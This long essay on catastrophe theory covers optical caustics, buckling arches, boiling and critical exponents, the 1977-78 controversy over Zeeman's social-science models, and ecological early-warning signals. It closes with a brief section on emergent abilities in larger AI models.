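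Michael Berry, a physicist at Bristol, connected caustics to Thom's classification in *Waves and Thom's theorem* (1976). As Berry recalled in *Catastrophes and Waves* in 1990, he found Thom's book mysterious and relied on an unpublished explanation by Zeeman. He first applied the ideas to atoms scattering from solid surfaces. He turned to optics after noticing how irregular water droplets distort lights, and after a colleague remarked on the patterns sunlight makes through rippled bathroom glass.

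The paper also used the catastrophes to predict wave patterns. If light travelled only as rays, a caustic would be infinitely bright. In the fold, the two rays that reach a point at distance a inside the edge each have a brightness proportional to 1/√a, which grows without limit as a shrinks. But light is a wave, so one has to add up the contributions from every starting point, each with a phase set by its path length. For the fold, this means integrating cos(x³/3 − ax) over all x, an integral that George Airy studied in 1838.

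Airy's integral puts the brightest fringe 1.02 units inside the edge. At the edge, the light has 44% of that peak brightness, and outside it fades quickly. The first three dark fringes lie at 2.34, 4.09 and 5.52 units. The size of a unit depends on the wavelength and the lens, but the ratios between these distances are fixed, so the second gap between dark fringes must be 82% of the first. A photograph of the fringes could show this prediction to be wrong. T. Pearcey had worked out the pattern for the cusp in 1946, and Berry showed that every catastrophe on the list has its own integral.

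The best-known test used the elliptic umbilic, which has two state variables and three controls. Berry, Nye and Wright (1979), in *The elliptic umbilic diffraction catastrophe*, passed light through a water drop with a triangular outline and photographed slices of the pattern at different distances. Simmons and Weiner (2015), in *Topology, Geometry, and Stability*, give the path length for this lens as

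P = ξ³ − 3ξη² − z(ξ² + η²) − xξ − yη

Here ξ and η are a ray's position on the lens, x and y its position on the screen, and z the distance from the focus, all in scaled units. Two rays merge where ξ² + η² = z²/9, which is a circle on the lens. On the screen that circle becomes a three-cornered figure with inward-curving sides, and its corners lie z² from the centre. Doubling the distance from the focus should therefore make the figure four times as wide. Four rays reach each point inside the figure and two reach each point outside it. Inside, the waves of the four rays interfere to make a lattice of bright spots. The spots in the photographs matched the positions calculated from the integral.

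Experimenters have since produced the rest of the hierarchy. In *Optical catastrophes of the swallowtail and butterfly beams* (2017), Zannotti, Diebel and colleagues shaped light into swallowtail and butterfly forms and recorded them. Their *Dynamics of the optical swallowtail catastrophe* (2017) showed that some swallowtail beams turn into butterfly caustics as they travel, while others decay into cusps. Fraysse and colleagues found that beams of electrons and ions in microscopes form the same shapes, and used them to derive relations between a lens's errors, which could give engineers a quick way to measure those errors.

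Thom's seven forms are not a complete list even in optics. In *The Catastrophe Optics of Liquid Drop Lenses*, Nye (1986) studied drops with a square outline. Their caustics belong to a higher catastrophe whose shape depends on a continuous number that no smooth change of coordinates can remove. Nye varied that number from −6 to +2 by altering the outline. Some families of particle paths also have stable caustics that are not on the list, because the energy of a physical system has a special form and cannot change in every way Thom's theorem allows.

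### Why a loaded arch snaps

In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler studied the problem of the strip of card that snaps downward when somebody pushes on it. The simplest version has two rigid rods of length 1, joined in the middle by a springy hinge of stiffness μ. A force B pushes the two ends together, and a load A presses down on the hinge. The state variable is the angle θ between each rod and the horizontal.

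The energy has three parts. The hinge bends through 2θ and stores 2μθ². The ends move together by 2(1 − cos θ), which releases 2B(1 − cos θ). Raising the load to height sin θ costs A sin θ. Altogether,

V = 2μθ² − 2B(1 − cos θ) + A sin θ

When θ is small, 1 − cos θ is close to θ²/2 − θ⁴/24. The θ² terms then add up to (2μ − B)θ², so the flat position becomes unstable as B passes 2μ. Close to that point, and with a small load, the energy is approximately

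V = (μ/6)θ⁴ − (B − 2μ)θ² + Aθ

Multiplying by 3/(2μ) gives the standard cusp, with a = −3A/(2μ) and b = 3(B − 2μ)/μ. Load is the normal factor and compression the splitting factor, as Zeeman said, and here both come with units. Putting them into 27a² = 4b³ gives the load at which the arch snaps:

A = (4/3)(B − 2μ)^(3/2)/√μ

Suppose the compression is 4% above the buckling point, so B = 2.08μ. Without a load, the rods stand at about 28 degrees. As the load grows, they sink to about 16 degrees, and then the arch snaps through. The formula gives a critical load of 0.0302μ, and the full energy, without approximation, gives 0.0309μ. At 1% above the buckling point, the critical load is one-eighth as large. An experimenter can measure μ by bending the hinge gently, without making the arch snap, and then predict the load at which it will snap.

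The delay rule also has a physical justification here. Friction in the hinge and the air stops the arch from swinging, and the random motion of its molecules is far too weak to push it over the hilltop, so it stays in its valley until the valley disappears.

### Boiling as a cusp

In 1873 Johannes van der Waals wrote an equation for fluids that allows for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. Kadanoff gives it in a form that suits most simple fluids, with the pressure p, temperature T and density n each divided by its value at the critical point:

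(p + 3n²)(1/n − 1/3) = 8T/3

David Fowler, the Warwick mathematician who translated Thom's book, showed in 1972 that this is a cusp. To see it, measure everything from the critical point, with n = 1 + x, T = 1 + t and p = 1 + π (here π is just a small change in pressure). Multiplying out gives

x³ + (8t + π)x/3 + (8t − 2π)/3 = 0

This is exactly the cusp equation, with a = (2π − 8t)/3 and b = −(8t + π)/3. Density is the state variable, with liquid on the upper sheet and gas on the lower one, and the critical point is the tip of the cusp. Zeeman presented boiling this way in 1976, with temperature and pressure as conflicting factors.

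At 90% of the critical temperature, the equation makes liquid and gas equally stable at 0.647 of the critical pressure, but the liquid's valley doesn't vanish until the pressure falls to 0.42 of critical. Ordinary boiling follows Maxwell's convention and happens at the higher pressure, because the random motion of huge numbers of molecules soon starts a bubble somewhere. Clean, undisturbed liquids can stay liquid some way below that pressure. Zeeman mentioned that particle physicists used this in bubble chambers, where superheated liquid boils along the track of a particle.

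The cusp model also correctly implies that a liquid can become a gas without boiling, if it is heated under high pressure along a path around the cusp's tip. This tip is the critical point, which for water is at about 647 kelvin and 22 megapascals. Physicists have tried to extend the boundary between liquid and gas beyond it by marking where some property, such as the fluid's compressibility, peaks. *Thermodynamic Crossovers in Supercritical Matter* (Xu and Baggioli, 2026) showed that the resulting line depends on the path along which one looks for the peak, and that infinitely many pairs of lines obey the same scaling laws. Adding a smooth term to the free energy also shifts the lines but does not move the critical point. A peak in one measured quantity can therefore mark a real change in the fluid without marking a boundary between two phases.

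### The exponent that doesn't fit

The van der Waals cusp predicts how the densities of liquid and gas converge near the critical point. Liquid and gas are equally stable where a = 0, which means π = 4t and therefore b = −4t. Their densities, in units of the critical density, are then 1 + 2√|t| and 1 − 2√|t|. At 1% below the critical temperature, the liquid has 1.2 times the critical density and the gas 0.8 times. The difference shrinks to zero in proportion to |t|^β, with β = 1/2.

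Measurements give a critical exponent β of about 0.33. Van der Waals already knew that his equation failed near the critical point. *Conformal bootstrap* (2025) compares laboratory results with three theoretical methods, and its most precise figures give β = 0.326. In the two-dimensional Ising model, which represents a magnet as a lattice of up-and-down spins, β is exactly 1/8.

| System | β | \|t\|^β at 1% below the critical temperature | \|t\|^β at 0.01% below |
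|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Waals cusp | 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Real fluids, three-dimensional Ising model | 0.326 | 0.22 | 0.050 |
| Two-dimensional Ising model | 1/8 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Each fluid also has a constant that multiplies these factors, so it is fairer to compare values along a row. Between 1% and 0.01%, the density difference should shrink tenfold under the cusp model, but in real fluids it shrinks only about 4.5-fold.

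Thom's theorem allows any smooth change of coordinates, but none can correct this error. Close to the critical point, a smooth reversible change only multiplies small distances by a constant, so it leaves the power at 1/2. This power is one of the few numbers the theorem fixes. Landau's general theory, which covers van der Waals's fluid and Weiss's magnet, makes the same error. It predicts 1/2 for every critical point, as *Rare region effects at classical, quantum, and non-equilibrium phase transitions* explains.

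### Fluctuations at every scale

Van der Waals assumed that the density is the same everywhere in the fluid, an averaging step like Weiss's. *Synchronization of Coupled Oscillators* (2020) traces the wrong exponent to this step, because it ignores local variations. Far from the critical point, these variations are small and short-lived, and averaging works well. Near it, patches of liquid-like and gas-like density appear at all sizes up to a limit called the correlation length, which grows as |t|^(−0.63). The basic size of the correlation length is comparable to the spacing between molecules. The correlation length is about 18 times that size at 1% from the critical temperature and about 330 times at 0.01%.

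At the critical point patches can be any size, and all of them contribute to the free energy. The sum is no longer a smooth function, so it lacks the expansion in powers of x that the classification theorem starts from. According to *Empirical relationship as a stepping-stone to theory* (2008), catastrophe theory should apply to phase transitions outside the critical region. Even there, *Emergent Relativity* warns that smooth formulas fitted to a fluid on one side of a phase boundary generally give nonsense on the other.

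Kenneth Wilson solved the problem in the early 1970s with the renormalization group, a method for removing small-scale detail step by step and tracking how the description changes. A chain of spins shows the procedure. Let K be the strength with which neighbours align, relative to the temperature. If we sum over both states of every second spin, the remaining spins form a chain of the same kind with a new strength K′, where

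tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

Starting from K = 1, repeated steps reduce tanh K from 0.76 to 0.58, 0.34, 0.11 and 0.01. The coupling shrinks toward zero, so spins far apart are independent, which is why a chain never orders above absolute zero.

In three dimensions, the steps leave one critical coupling unchanged, and any small departure from it grows. Each time the block size doubles, the distance from the critical temperature roughly triples and the average magnetisation rises by a factor of about 1.43. Since 3^0.326 is about 1.43, the magnetisation varies as the distance to the power 0.326. In the cusp, the factor would be √3, or about 1.73. Each step is smooth, and the unusual exponent arises because the step can be repeated without end. A cube of a million spins, 100 on a side, allows fewer than seven doublings, which is why the magnetisation curve of a finite magnet is steep but still smooth.

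The method also explains universality, in which materials with different microscopic details share the same critical exponents. Carbon dioxide, water and magnets with one preferred axis all have β near 0.326. The effects of most details of the interactions shrink as the blocks grow. The exponents collected in *Seven- and eight-loop critical exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model* (Shapoval, Honchar and colleagues, 2026) imply that, in the three-dimensional Ising class, the slowest of these effects to disappear falls to about 56% of its previous size each time the block size doubles. The critical exponents therefore depend mainly on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter. This claim is narrower than Landau's, which gives every material the same exponents.

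Dimension determines how many neighbours a part has to average over. Above four dimensions, fluctuations no longer affect the exponent, and 1/2 is correct. It is also correct when every part interacts equally with every other, as in the psychologists' idealised network of symptoms. Wilson and Michael Fisher calculated exponents by starting from four dimensions and treating the difference between four and the actual dimension as small. Their first correction lowers β from 1/2 to 1/3, already close to the measured value. Shapoval and colleagues extended the calculation to the seventh and eighth orders and still found a slight disagreement with the most precise results from other methods. The two-dimensional Ising model has an exact solution, but *Critical Ising Model on the Periodic Cubic Lattice* (2026) notes that the three-dimensional one has none.

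### Derived and assumed potentials

These cases suggest sorting all the applications by whether the potential is derived from laws or measurements that don't depend on the jump it is meant to explain, or assumed, with the jumps as the only evidence for it. The optical path length and the energy of the arch are derived. Zeeman's likelihood function for the dog is assumed, because he inferred its two peaks from the behaviour he wanted to explain. The surfaces for Gartree Prison and the stock exchange are also assumed. Even critics who rejected those models accepted the physical applications as sound.

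Deriving a potential does not guarantee a cusp. The Hodgkin-Huxley nerve equations came from measurements, but they have no cusp with the standard constants. The exact free energy of a fluid is also derived, but it isn't smooth at the critical point. When a derived model fails, a physicist can find out which approximation was wrong and replace it, whereas a modeller who assumed the potential can only try another surface.

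Someone who already has the potential may have little need for catastrophe theory. Simmons and Weiner say that Berry, Nye and Wright got their most important results from ordinary optics and used catastrophe theory alongside it. The theory did show which caustics survive small flaws, and it also saves work. Fraysse and colleagues find the whole caustic from two conditions on the path length, without tracing each ray.

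Simmons and Weiner's proposal shows how easily users of the method can move from one kind of potential to the other. After describing the triangular drop, they turn to proteins, the chains of molecules that fold into fixed shapes in living cells. They conjecture that natural selection has favoured proteins whose folding involves a catastrophe. They provisionally take the angles along the chain as controls and say that they don't know how many state variables there are. Berry's group could use the path length to calculate where each of the drop's bright spots should fall, but the protein model has no formula yet from which to calculate a shape.

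## The dispute of 1977-78 and its aftermath

Berry's work on light appeared within a few years of Zeeman's models of prison riots and stock market crashes, but the press wrote mainly about Zeeman's models. The mathematicians who attacked catastrophe theory in 1977 were reacting to that publicity as well as to the models.

### The vogue

*Science News* ran a feature on the theory in October 1974, and *Newsweek* covered it in January 1976. The English translation of Thom's book was widely reviewed, which is unusual for a work of mathematics. David Tulloch, who argues for the theory in *Does catastrophe theory represent a major development in mathematics?*, attributes some of this attention to the name. Poston explains in a later encyclopedia entry that the French word suggests a sudden break and not necessarily a disaster. In English it made people think of collapsing bridges and nuclear war,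 and some reports suggested that the theory could help predict and avoid them. Other reports wrongly said that the Gartree researchers had spied on prisoners with hidden cameras.

Supporters also made large claims. The mathematician Stephen Smale noted that the announcement of a spring 1977 lecture by Zeeman at Northwestern University quoted a description of the theory as the most important development in mathematics since calculus.

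By then the theory had spread to many subjects. According to Rosser, Amson modelled the density of cities with a cusp in 1975, using rent and "opulence" as controls, and Mees used the butterfly catastrophe to model the revival of medieval cities. Dendrinos later applied the parabolic umbilic to slums. Woodcock modelled political revolutions with a cusp, using political control and popular involvement as controls. Zwick (1978), in *Dialectics and Catastrophe*, matched the elementary catastrophes to principles of Hegelian and Marxist philosophy, such as the change of quantity into quality. Szpiro (2006), in *The Crash of Catastrophe Theory*, adds applications to strikes, traffic jams and shifts in the sounds of languages, and remarks that many people owned Thom's book without opening it.

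Rosser thinks people were ready to hear about sudden change because food and oil prices had just risen sharply and radical politics was common.

### The attack

Héctor Sussmann, a mathematician at Rutgers University, published his first long article on the subject, *Catastrophe theory*, in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 1975. A second, *Catastrophe Theory: A Preliminary Critical Study* (1976), dealt only with political science, sociology and economics. Sussmann warned readers that he had a "neo-positivist, Popperian" view of science (Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations), and he therefore left out Thom's own applied work, apart from one example.

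In February 1977, Sussmann and his colleague Raphael Zahler began circulating a critique as a preprint. In April, after interviewing many experts, Gina Kolata reported on the controversy in *Science* under the headline "Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes". In October, Zahler and Sussmann published a five-page attack in *Nature*, "Claims and Accomplishments of Applied Catastrophe Theory". The full hundred-page critique appeared in *Synthese* in 1978, and *Behavioral Science* printed a modified version, which used the war model as its example.

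The critics were harsh. Tulloch quotes Sussmann and Zahler as calling the theory one of many attempts "to deduce the world by thought alone", and the mathematician Marc Kac as calling it "the height of scientific irresponsibility".

In November 1978 the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* printed Smale's review of Zeeman's *Selected Papers*, the source of the story about the lecture announcement. Smale had been in close contact with Thom and Zeeman in the early 1970s, and Rosser reports that he encouraged the economist Hal Varian to study catastrophe theory. In an undated remark reprinted in quotablemath's *catastrophe theory ii* (2021), Smale called the theory "more a philosophy than mathematics". He thought it arbitrarily joined two of the most basic ideas in modern mathematics, dynamical systems and the singularities of maps.

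Before the end of 1977, *Nature* published replies from Zeeman, Stewart, Woodcock, the mathematician John Guckenheimer and others. Berry, whose own predictions had come from the mathematics of light, wrote *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977). In *On deducing the presence of catastrophes* (1978), Poston said that the letter writers had pointed out many errors and misquotations in the attack, and that Zahler's answer added new ones. He also complained that Zahler and Sussmann had criticised a model of how proteins unfold without knowing that its inventors had already dealt with the objections in two later papers.

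Rosser agrees that some of the charges look petty now, such as the complaint that important papers had first appeared in conference proceedings without peer review. In 1979 a satire of the critics appeared under the names Fussbudget and Snarler. But errors and bad manners on either side don't show whether the general arguments were right.

### Does a cusp model only restate the jump?

Sussmann and Zahler mainly objected that modellers start from a sudden change, draw a surface with a fold in it, and then offer the fold as an explanation of the change.

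Stewart replied that the same could be said of any law fitted to data. Ohm's law, that voltage is proportional to current, adds nothing to the measurements on a single wire, but it introduces resistance, which one can compare between wires and temperatures. Similarly, nobody can ask how the size of a hysteresis loop varies between species of fish until somebody has recognised that there is a loop.

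This reply is good when someone goes on to measure the loop, and Stewart had examples. Colgan, Nowell and Stokes used a wooden dummy to stage attacks on the nests of pumpkinseed sunfish. A sunfish attacked when the dummy came within about 13 centimetres of the nest and gave up when it had retreated to about 18. Zeeman had predicted that the second distance would be larger, though a slow reaction could also produce this difference. The two distances gave the researchers a new idea about how nests fit together in a lake. If two nests are 31 centimetres apart, the outer boundary of each touches the inner boundary of the other, leaving a strip 5 centimetres wide where a passing fish provokes neither owner. With a single boundary, nests would sit edge to edge, and any fish looking for food would have to fight its way across the lake.

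Stewart's medical example is stronger. After surgeons removed part of an overactive thyroid, about one patient in three developed an underactive one, because the pituitary gland stopped responding properly to the hormone that controls it. Fritz Seif, a researcher in Tübingen, devised a measure of this response and took 422 readings. The readings fell into two groups at some levels of the other hormones and into one group at others, so he tried a cusp model. If the healthy state is stable in its own right, a temporary push should restore it. Seif therefore proposed injecting the hormone thyrotropin until the response jumped, and then stopping. Stewart reports that this worked, though he doesn't say for how many patients. If the response curve had merely been steep, the patients would have relapsed when the injections stopped, so the cusp model predicted a lasting recovery as well as the jump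 that Seif already knew about.

A third case went partly against the model. Stewart and the psychologist Peter Peregoy showed students a set of drawings that changed by small steps from a man's face to a kneeling woman. On the first run through a sequence, the students kept seeing the first figure after the second had become the better match, as the cusp with delay predicts. When they went back through the sequence, they had learned to expect the change, and they switched near the point where the two interpretations were equally good, or slightly before it. The delay rule failed for viewers with a little experience, which is a reason for caution in applying it to governments.

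Sussmann and Zahler's complaint was right about the models of quarrels, self-pity and revolution, where nobody measured anything beyond the jumps, but it did not hold for every catastrophe model.

### What Thom's theorem adds

Sussmann and Zahler also argued that the models used no deep mathematics, and that Thom's theorem was "inherently uninformative for applications". Most of the models used only the fold and the cusp, which were known before the theorem, so the critics were mostly right on this point.

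Stewart answered that the theorem does not describe every sudden change, and that people who thought so had misunderstood popular articles. He thought it showed which forms are natural to try first, because they survive small changes in the equations. This helps engineers, whose formulas are nearly right, much more than anyone modelling a dog's behaviour, because nobody knows whether the formula assumed for the dog is close to a true one.

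Critics also said the modellers had not shown that a potential function existed. Woodcock and Monte Davis, who supported the theory, admitted in their 1978 book that the classification is impossible without one.

A system with one state variable always has a potential, because adding up the slope from left to right gives the height of the landscape. A system with two or more variables moves straight downhill only if every two variables affect each other's rates of change equally. Predators and prey do not, because prey increase the number of predators and predators reduce the number of prey. Their populations can also cycle, which a ball rolling downhill cannot do. The economist Yves Balasko, who had used the theory himself, sided with the critics for this reason.

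Rosser cites a partial solution that the economist Lorenz proposed for economic models in 1989. A modeller may not need a true potential if some quantity always falls as the system moves, as height does for the ball. But without equations, a modeller generally cannot show that such a quantity exists.

Later mathematics has narrowed the objection. When two equilibria of an ordinary system merge and vanish in a fold, movement along one direction becomes very slow while the others still settle quickly, so close to the fold the system behaves as if it had one variable. *Elementary catastrophes underlying bifurcations of vector fields and PDEs* (Jeffrey, 2023) extends a method for finding such points to systems with many variables and no potential, and applies it to chemicals that react and spread. A system without a potential can therefore still have folds or cusps, but the modeller also has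 to consider cycles and chaos, and needs equations to examine.

Some modellers also used time as a control variable, so that an economy could cross a fold simply because time passed. Guckenheimer had pointed out in 1973 that the theory does not allow this. Thom answered that the catastrophe could be part of a larger system that includes time, if the two fit together in a suitably general way. Rosser accepts the principle but says modellers could hardly ever check it in practice.

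The theorem is also local, and the critics objected to modellers who drew one cusp across the whole range of their data. In Zeeman's machine, extending the formula from one tip of the diamond would miss the other three. In the stock-market model, Zeeman claimed that more speculators make a worse crash, but the theorem supports this only near the tip of the cusp. Poston, who defended the theory in 1978, later wrote that social scientists had not always appreciated that the theory is local or that they may have to stretch the variables before the standard shape fits.

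### Can any data be fitted to some surface?

Sussmann and Zahler argued that some surface passes through any set of points, so a fit to data from one region can never confirm the shape of the whole. The argument is correct, but it applies equally to straight lines, which nobody considers useless. Suppose y is 0, 1 and 2 when x is 0, 1 and 2. These measurements fit the line y = x exactly, but they also fit y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) and endless other curves. To decide between these two, we take a fourth measurement at x = 3, where the line predicts 3 and the curve predicts 9.

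Rosser makes the same objection about statistics. If the argument were valid, he says, no one could have confidence in any nonlinear model of an economy, and probably not in a linear one either. He thinks cusp models should meet the ordinary standards for such models and are not in principle harder to test. He adds that few of the critics who said the theory could not be used empirically seem to have known about Cobb's statistical methods. This is a little unfair to Sussmann and Zahler, because Cobb's first paper on these methods came out in 1978, when most of the attack was already in print.

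Stewart conceded part of the point with an example. A circle, a square, two crossing diagonals and a pair of parallel lines all perfectly fit four observations at the corners of a square. He doubted that asking which one fits best meant anything without more data. He proposed choosing a family of models before fitting and then comparing members of that family.

That doesn't fully protect a cusp model, since a modeller can choose the cusp family because the data already look like a cusp. A better safeguard is to keep the fitted surface fixed and test it on new observations. Neither side did this for the social models in 1977. The critics wrongly presented the lack of tests as proof that no test was possible.

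The choice of variables raises a similar difficulty. Woodcock's model of revolutions implies that high popular involvement always moves a dictatorship towards sudden change. Tulloch reports the obvious objections that mass involvement sometimes steadies a dictatorship, as in the early years of Nazi Germany, and that economic performance may matter more than either of the model's control variables. He replies that such models offer insights that can be considered alongside those of rival models. But a rival model with different variables would also produce a cusp, and the geometry would give no grounds for choosing between them.

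Rosser defends the theory in general but finds most of the criticism of the Gartree variables valid. Seif had much less freedom in choosing variables, because physiologists already knew which hormones control the pituitary. Variables fixed by earlier research support a model better than arguments that the modeller chose them honestly.

### Thom on prediction and analogy

Thom, unlike Zeeman, defended the theory as a way of understanding and classifying, and left out measurement almost entirely. By 1983 he had come to agree with Zeeman's critics, writing that their main complaint about the models' practical weakness "has been in essence well founded".

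Deakin (2006), in *History of Mathematics*, traces this to structuralism, a movement in linguistics and anthropology that studied the relations between things more than the things themselves. Deakin, an Australian mathematician who organised Thom's visit to Australia in 1976, uses traditional kinship as an example. In some societies each person belongs to a clan, and rules determine which clan a man marries into and which clan his children join. Among the Kariera of north-western Australia, the sons of a Karimera man are Burung, and their sons are Karimera again. A few axioms cover all such societies, and mathematicians can use algebra to list the possible systems. The theory doesn't explain why the Kariera have their system and other peoples have different ones. Deakin calls theories like this descriptive rather than predictive, and says that Thom's aim was "the reduction of arbitrariness".

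Critics charged that the theory gave only analogies. Thom replied that its proper aim was "to classify all possible types of analogous situations" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Catastrophe Theory Quotes*). In interviews published in 1991 as *To Predict Is Not to Explain*, he said that he took the word "metaphor" as a compliment. Solving for Pattern's *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* quotes him as saying in the same interviews that analogies are strict relations and can often be expressed in exact mathematics. *Catastrophe theory and its critics* (Boutot, 1993) defended the theory along the same lines, accepting that its practical results were limited but arguing that it was more valuable for understanding reality than for acting on it.

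This view had already led Thom into a quarrel with Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Thom said that the genetic code could no more explain how an embryo takes shape than an alphabet could explain an unknown language. Crick decided that Thom did not understand how science works. Deakin sides with Crick, because genes switch one another on and off and so help direct the process. On the alphabet comparison, he adds that once scholars had deciphered the script of ancient Hittite, they could recognise the language as related to ones they knew and translate it.

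Thom's position answers the complaint that the theory fails to predict by not promising prediction. But a theory that doesn't promise predictions is of little use to a prison governor or an investor. Thom's position also needs a way to tell good analogies from bad ones. Physicists can check the analogy between fluids and magnets by comparing their critical exponents. Zeeman's models of a dog and a government have no such check, and they share a cusp only because he drew the same surface for each.

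### Folds without the name

Poston and Stewart wrote in their 1978 textbook that catastrophe theory was "already beginning to disappear" as a separate subject because scientists were absorbing its techniques. Thom later said it had "died of its own success". He also called its fate a subtle sort of shipwreck, since his ideas had entered ordinary scientific language.

The theory's name became a liability. Rosser wrote in 2003 that no ambitious young economist would dare mention it except in ridicule or in a remote footnote, and that hardly any paper in a leading economics journal had mentioned it in ten years. In the 1990s the science writer John Horgan grouped it with cybernetics, chaos theory and complexity theory as intellectual fads. Thom had worried in 1977 that it might share the fate of cybernetics.

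Officials who funded research were more patient. The Navy-funded report of 1983 that carried Stewart's replies recommended funding projects in social science, but only those that named their variables and collected data. It advised against supporting research on organisations until such projects had shown whether the theory was useful. It also told proposal reviewers to watch for unsound accounts of Thom's theorem and authors who confused a model with reality.

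Ecologists kept using the mathematics. In a 1975 research report, *The Application of Catastrophe Theory to Ecological Systems*, Dixon Jones welcomed the theory because it could relate many seemingly different phenomena to one underlying structure. Three years later, he, Donald Ludwig and C. S. Holling published a model of the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips North American forests in sudden outbreaks. In their model, budworms multiply until they run short of foliage, and birds eat them at a rate that rises with their numbers and then levels off, because a bird can eat only so much. If x is the number of budworms in suitable units, they are in balance when

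r(1 − x/k) = x/(1 + x²)

Here k is the number of budworms that the foliage could support, and r is the budworms' growth relative to the birds' appetite. As the forest matures, r rises. With k = 10, the low state vanishes when r reaches 0.56, and x jumps from 1.1 to 7.7. The outbreak continues until r falls to 0.38, when x drops from 4.8 to 0.4. This model has a cusp, at k = 5.2 and r = 0.65, but its surface follows from assumptions about feeding that a biologist can check with birds and caterpillars, rather than from a guess based on the outbreaks.

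Rosser also cites Carl Walters's 1986 study of trout in the Great Lakes. Walters used a fold catastrophe to work out how to keep catches high without causing the fishery to collapse, a policy he called "surfing". Rosser thinks this refutes the claim that the theory had no practical use.

In 1979 Varian published a business cycle model with a cusp in which wealth is the splitting factor. Income can jump back after a recession, but if wealth has fallen far enough, the surface has only one sheet and recovery is slow, which Varian identified with a depression. Later economists built many models with several equilibria and sudden moves between them, usually without Thom's vocabulary. In 2003 Florian Wagener studied a polluted lake whose managers could do best by cleaning it up or by accepting the pollution, depending on the lake's state. He found the condition for this split in a type of cusp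 that Thom's book describes, though he did not mention catastrophe theory.

Public attention moved to chaos theory, which studies systems that follow exact rules but whose paths soon diverge if they start from slightly different points. After the stock market crashed in October 1987, many economists tried to explain the crash with chaos theory. According to Rosser, almost nobody turned to Zeeman's model, which he thinks suits a large sudden fall much better.

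### Early-warning signals

The next large claim about folds came from ecology, in a 2009 *Nature* review by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. They admitted that tipping points are extremely difficult to predict, but suggested that systems as different as lakes, climates and financial markets may show the same warning signs before they reach one.

As a fold approaches, the valley in the landscape becomes shallower, so the system takes longer to recover from a small knock. In the cusp with b = 3, the speed of recovery on the lower sheet is 3x² − 3, which falls from 6 at a = 0 to about 1.2 at a = 1.9 and about 0.35 at a = 1.99, just before the jump at a = 2. Small random knocks therefore add up, and the variance of the state grows about seventeenfold between a = 0 and a = 1.99. Successive readings also become more alike. If we measure the state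 every tenth of a time unit, the correlation between one reading and the next rises from 0.55 to 0.97 over the same range. A researcher can look for both changes in a record of the state without knowing the equations or the value of a.

That is an advantage over the models of the 1970s, because the signal should appear before the jump. The best evidence came from an experiment in which Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years, to push its food web from one state to another, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. They reported in *Science* in 2011 that warning signals were visible more than a year before the change was complete.

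But a shallow valley does not always lead to a fold. If b is held at −0.1, there is only one valley and the state can never jump. As a rises from −1 to 0, the speed of recovery still falls from about 2.9 to 0.1, so the variance grows about 29-fold and raises a false alarm. The alarm can also miss a jump, because a large random kick can push a system over the hilltop without any slowing beforehand, as in the example at a = 1 in the first section.

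Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings identified a further problem in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). Much of the evidence for warning signals came from historical records that researchers had chosen because they ended in a collapse. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a fold and picked out the runs that had crossed to the other state by chance. These runs showed the warning signals more often than they should have. To escape by chance, a system has to wander a long way up the side of its valley, which makes successive readings more alike and increases their spread. Finding the signals in past collapses therefore doesn't show that a fold caused those collapses, or that the signals would be reliable for a system whose future is unknown.

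The problem is worse when few systems are close to a fold. Suppose 20 lakes in 1,000 are close to one, and a test detects 80% of them but raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. It will flag 16 lakes correctly and 98 wrongly. Boettiger and Hastings recommended fitting explicit models, which were less prone to the bias, and noted that experiments with replicates avoid it.

The argument resembles the one over Gartree, since in both cases the researchers began with systems already known to have jumped. But the critics of 2012 measured how often the method went wrong and described a better one, and they did not dismiss the whole field.

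### Did the rejection go too far?

Rosser compares catastrophe theory to a share whose price rose too high in a bubble and then fell too low. He admits that the theory was hyped and that many applications were bad. But he argues that the fall went too far, since mathematicians never lost their respect for the theory, some economic models did meet its conditions, and critics of the stock-market model had relied on an assumption about rational traders that economists later gave up.

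Rosser is right that critics rejected some models for bad reasons, and that economists went on avoiding the name after those reasons had failed. But he praises models such as Tönu Puu and Martin Beckmann's work on regional trade for meeting the theory's mathematical conditions, and gives little evidence that they predicted anything. Some years after he wrote, economists fitted Zeeman's kind of cusp to share prices, and most of the support for it came from the weeks around one crash.

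The dispute also seems to have harmed science less than it harmed the theory's reputation, because researchers who needed a fold could still use one. Woodcock and Davis, in a passage reprinted by quotablemath (2023), had distinguished rigorous uses of the theory, which they thought were valuable, from "invocations" of it, which usually tell us nothing new. The rigorous uses continued in optics, engineering and ecology, often under other names. The rejection did most of its damage in the social sciences, where the rejected models were untested and where it probably discouraged some of the experiments that could have tested them.

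## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger AI models

The best-known claims of sudden change in AI take their vocabulary from physics rather than from Thom. Much of it goes back to Philip Anderson, an American physicist who later won a Nobel Prize. Anderson (1972) argued in *More Is Different* that knowing the laws of a system's parts is not enough to work out how a large collection of them will behave. In an ammonia molecule, for example, the nitrogen atom sits to one side of three hydrogen atoms and flips through to the other side about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips, so it keeps its handedness, even though the same quantum mechanics applies to all three.

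Like Kadanoff, Anderson held that phase transitions are sharp only in the limit of infinite size, and that an atomic nucleus merely approaches such behaviour. He also warned that there might be "no useful parallel" between complexity in simple physical systems and complexity in biology and culture. Language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, so they look more like the biological and cultural systems, for which he doubted the parallel.

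In a 2022 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied Anderson's idea to AI. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase in scale, and kept "phase transition" for the sharp ones. Uranium changes sharply when enough of it is in one place, whereas the specialisation of labour develops more gradually. One of his AI examples was also gradual. The price of a gigabyte of storage fell from more than $100,000 in 1981 to about $9,000 in 1990, which made it practical to build translation systems that learn from millions of sentences. Steinhardt concluded that forecasters who only extend existing trends should expect surprises.

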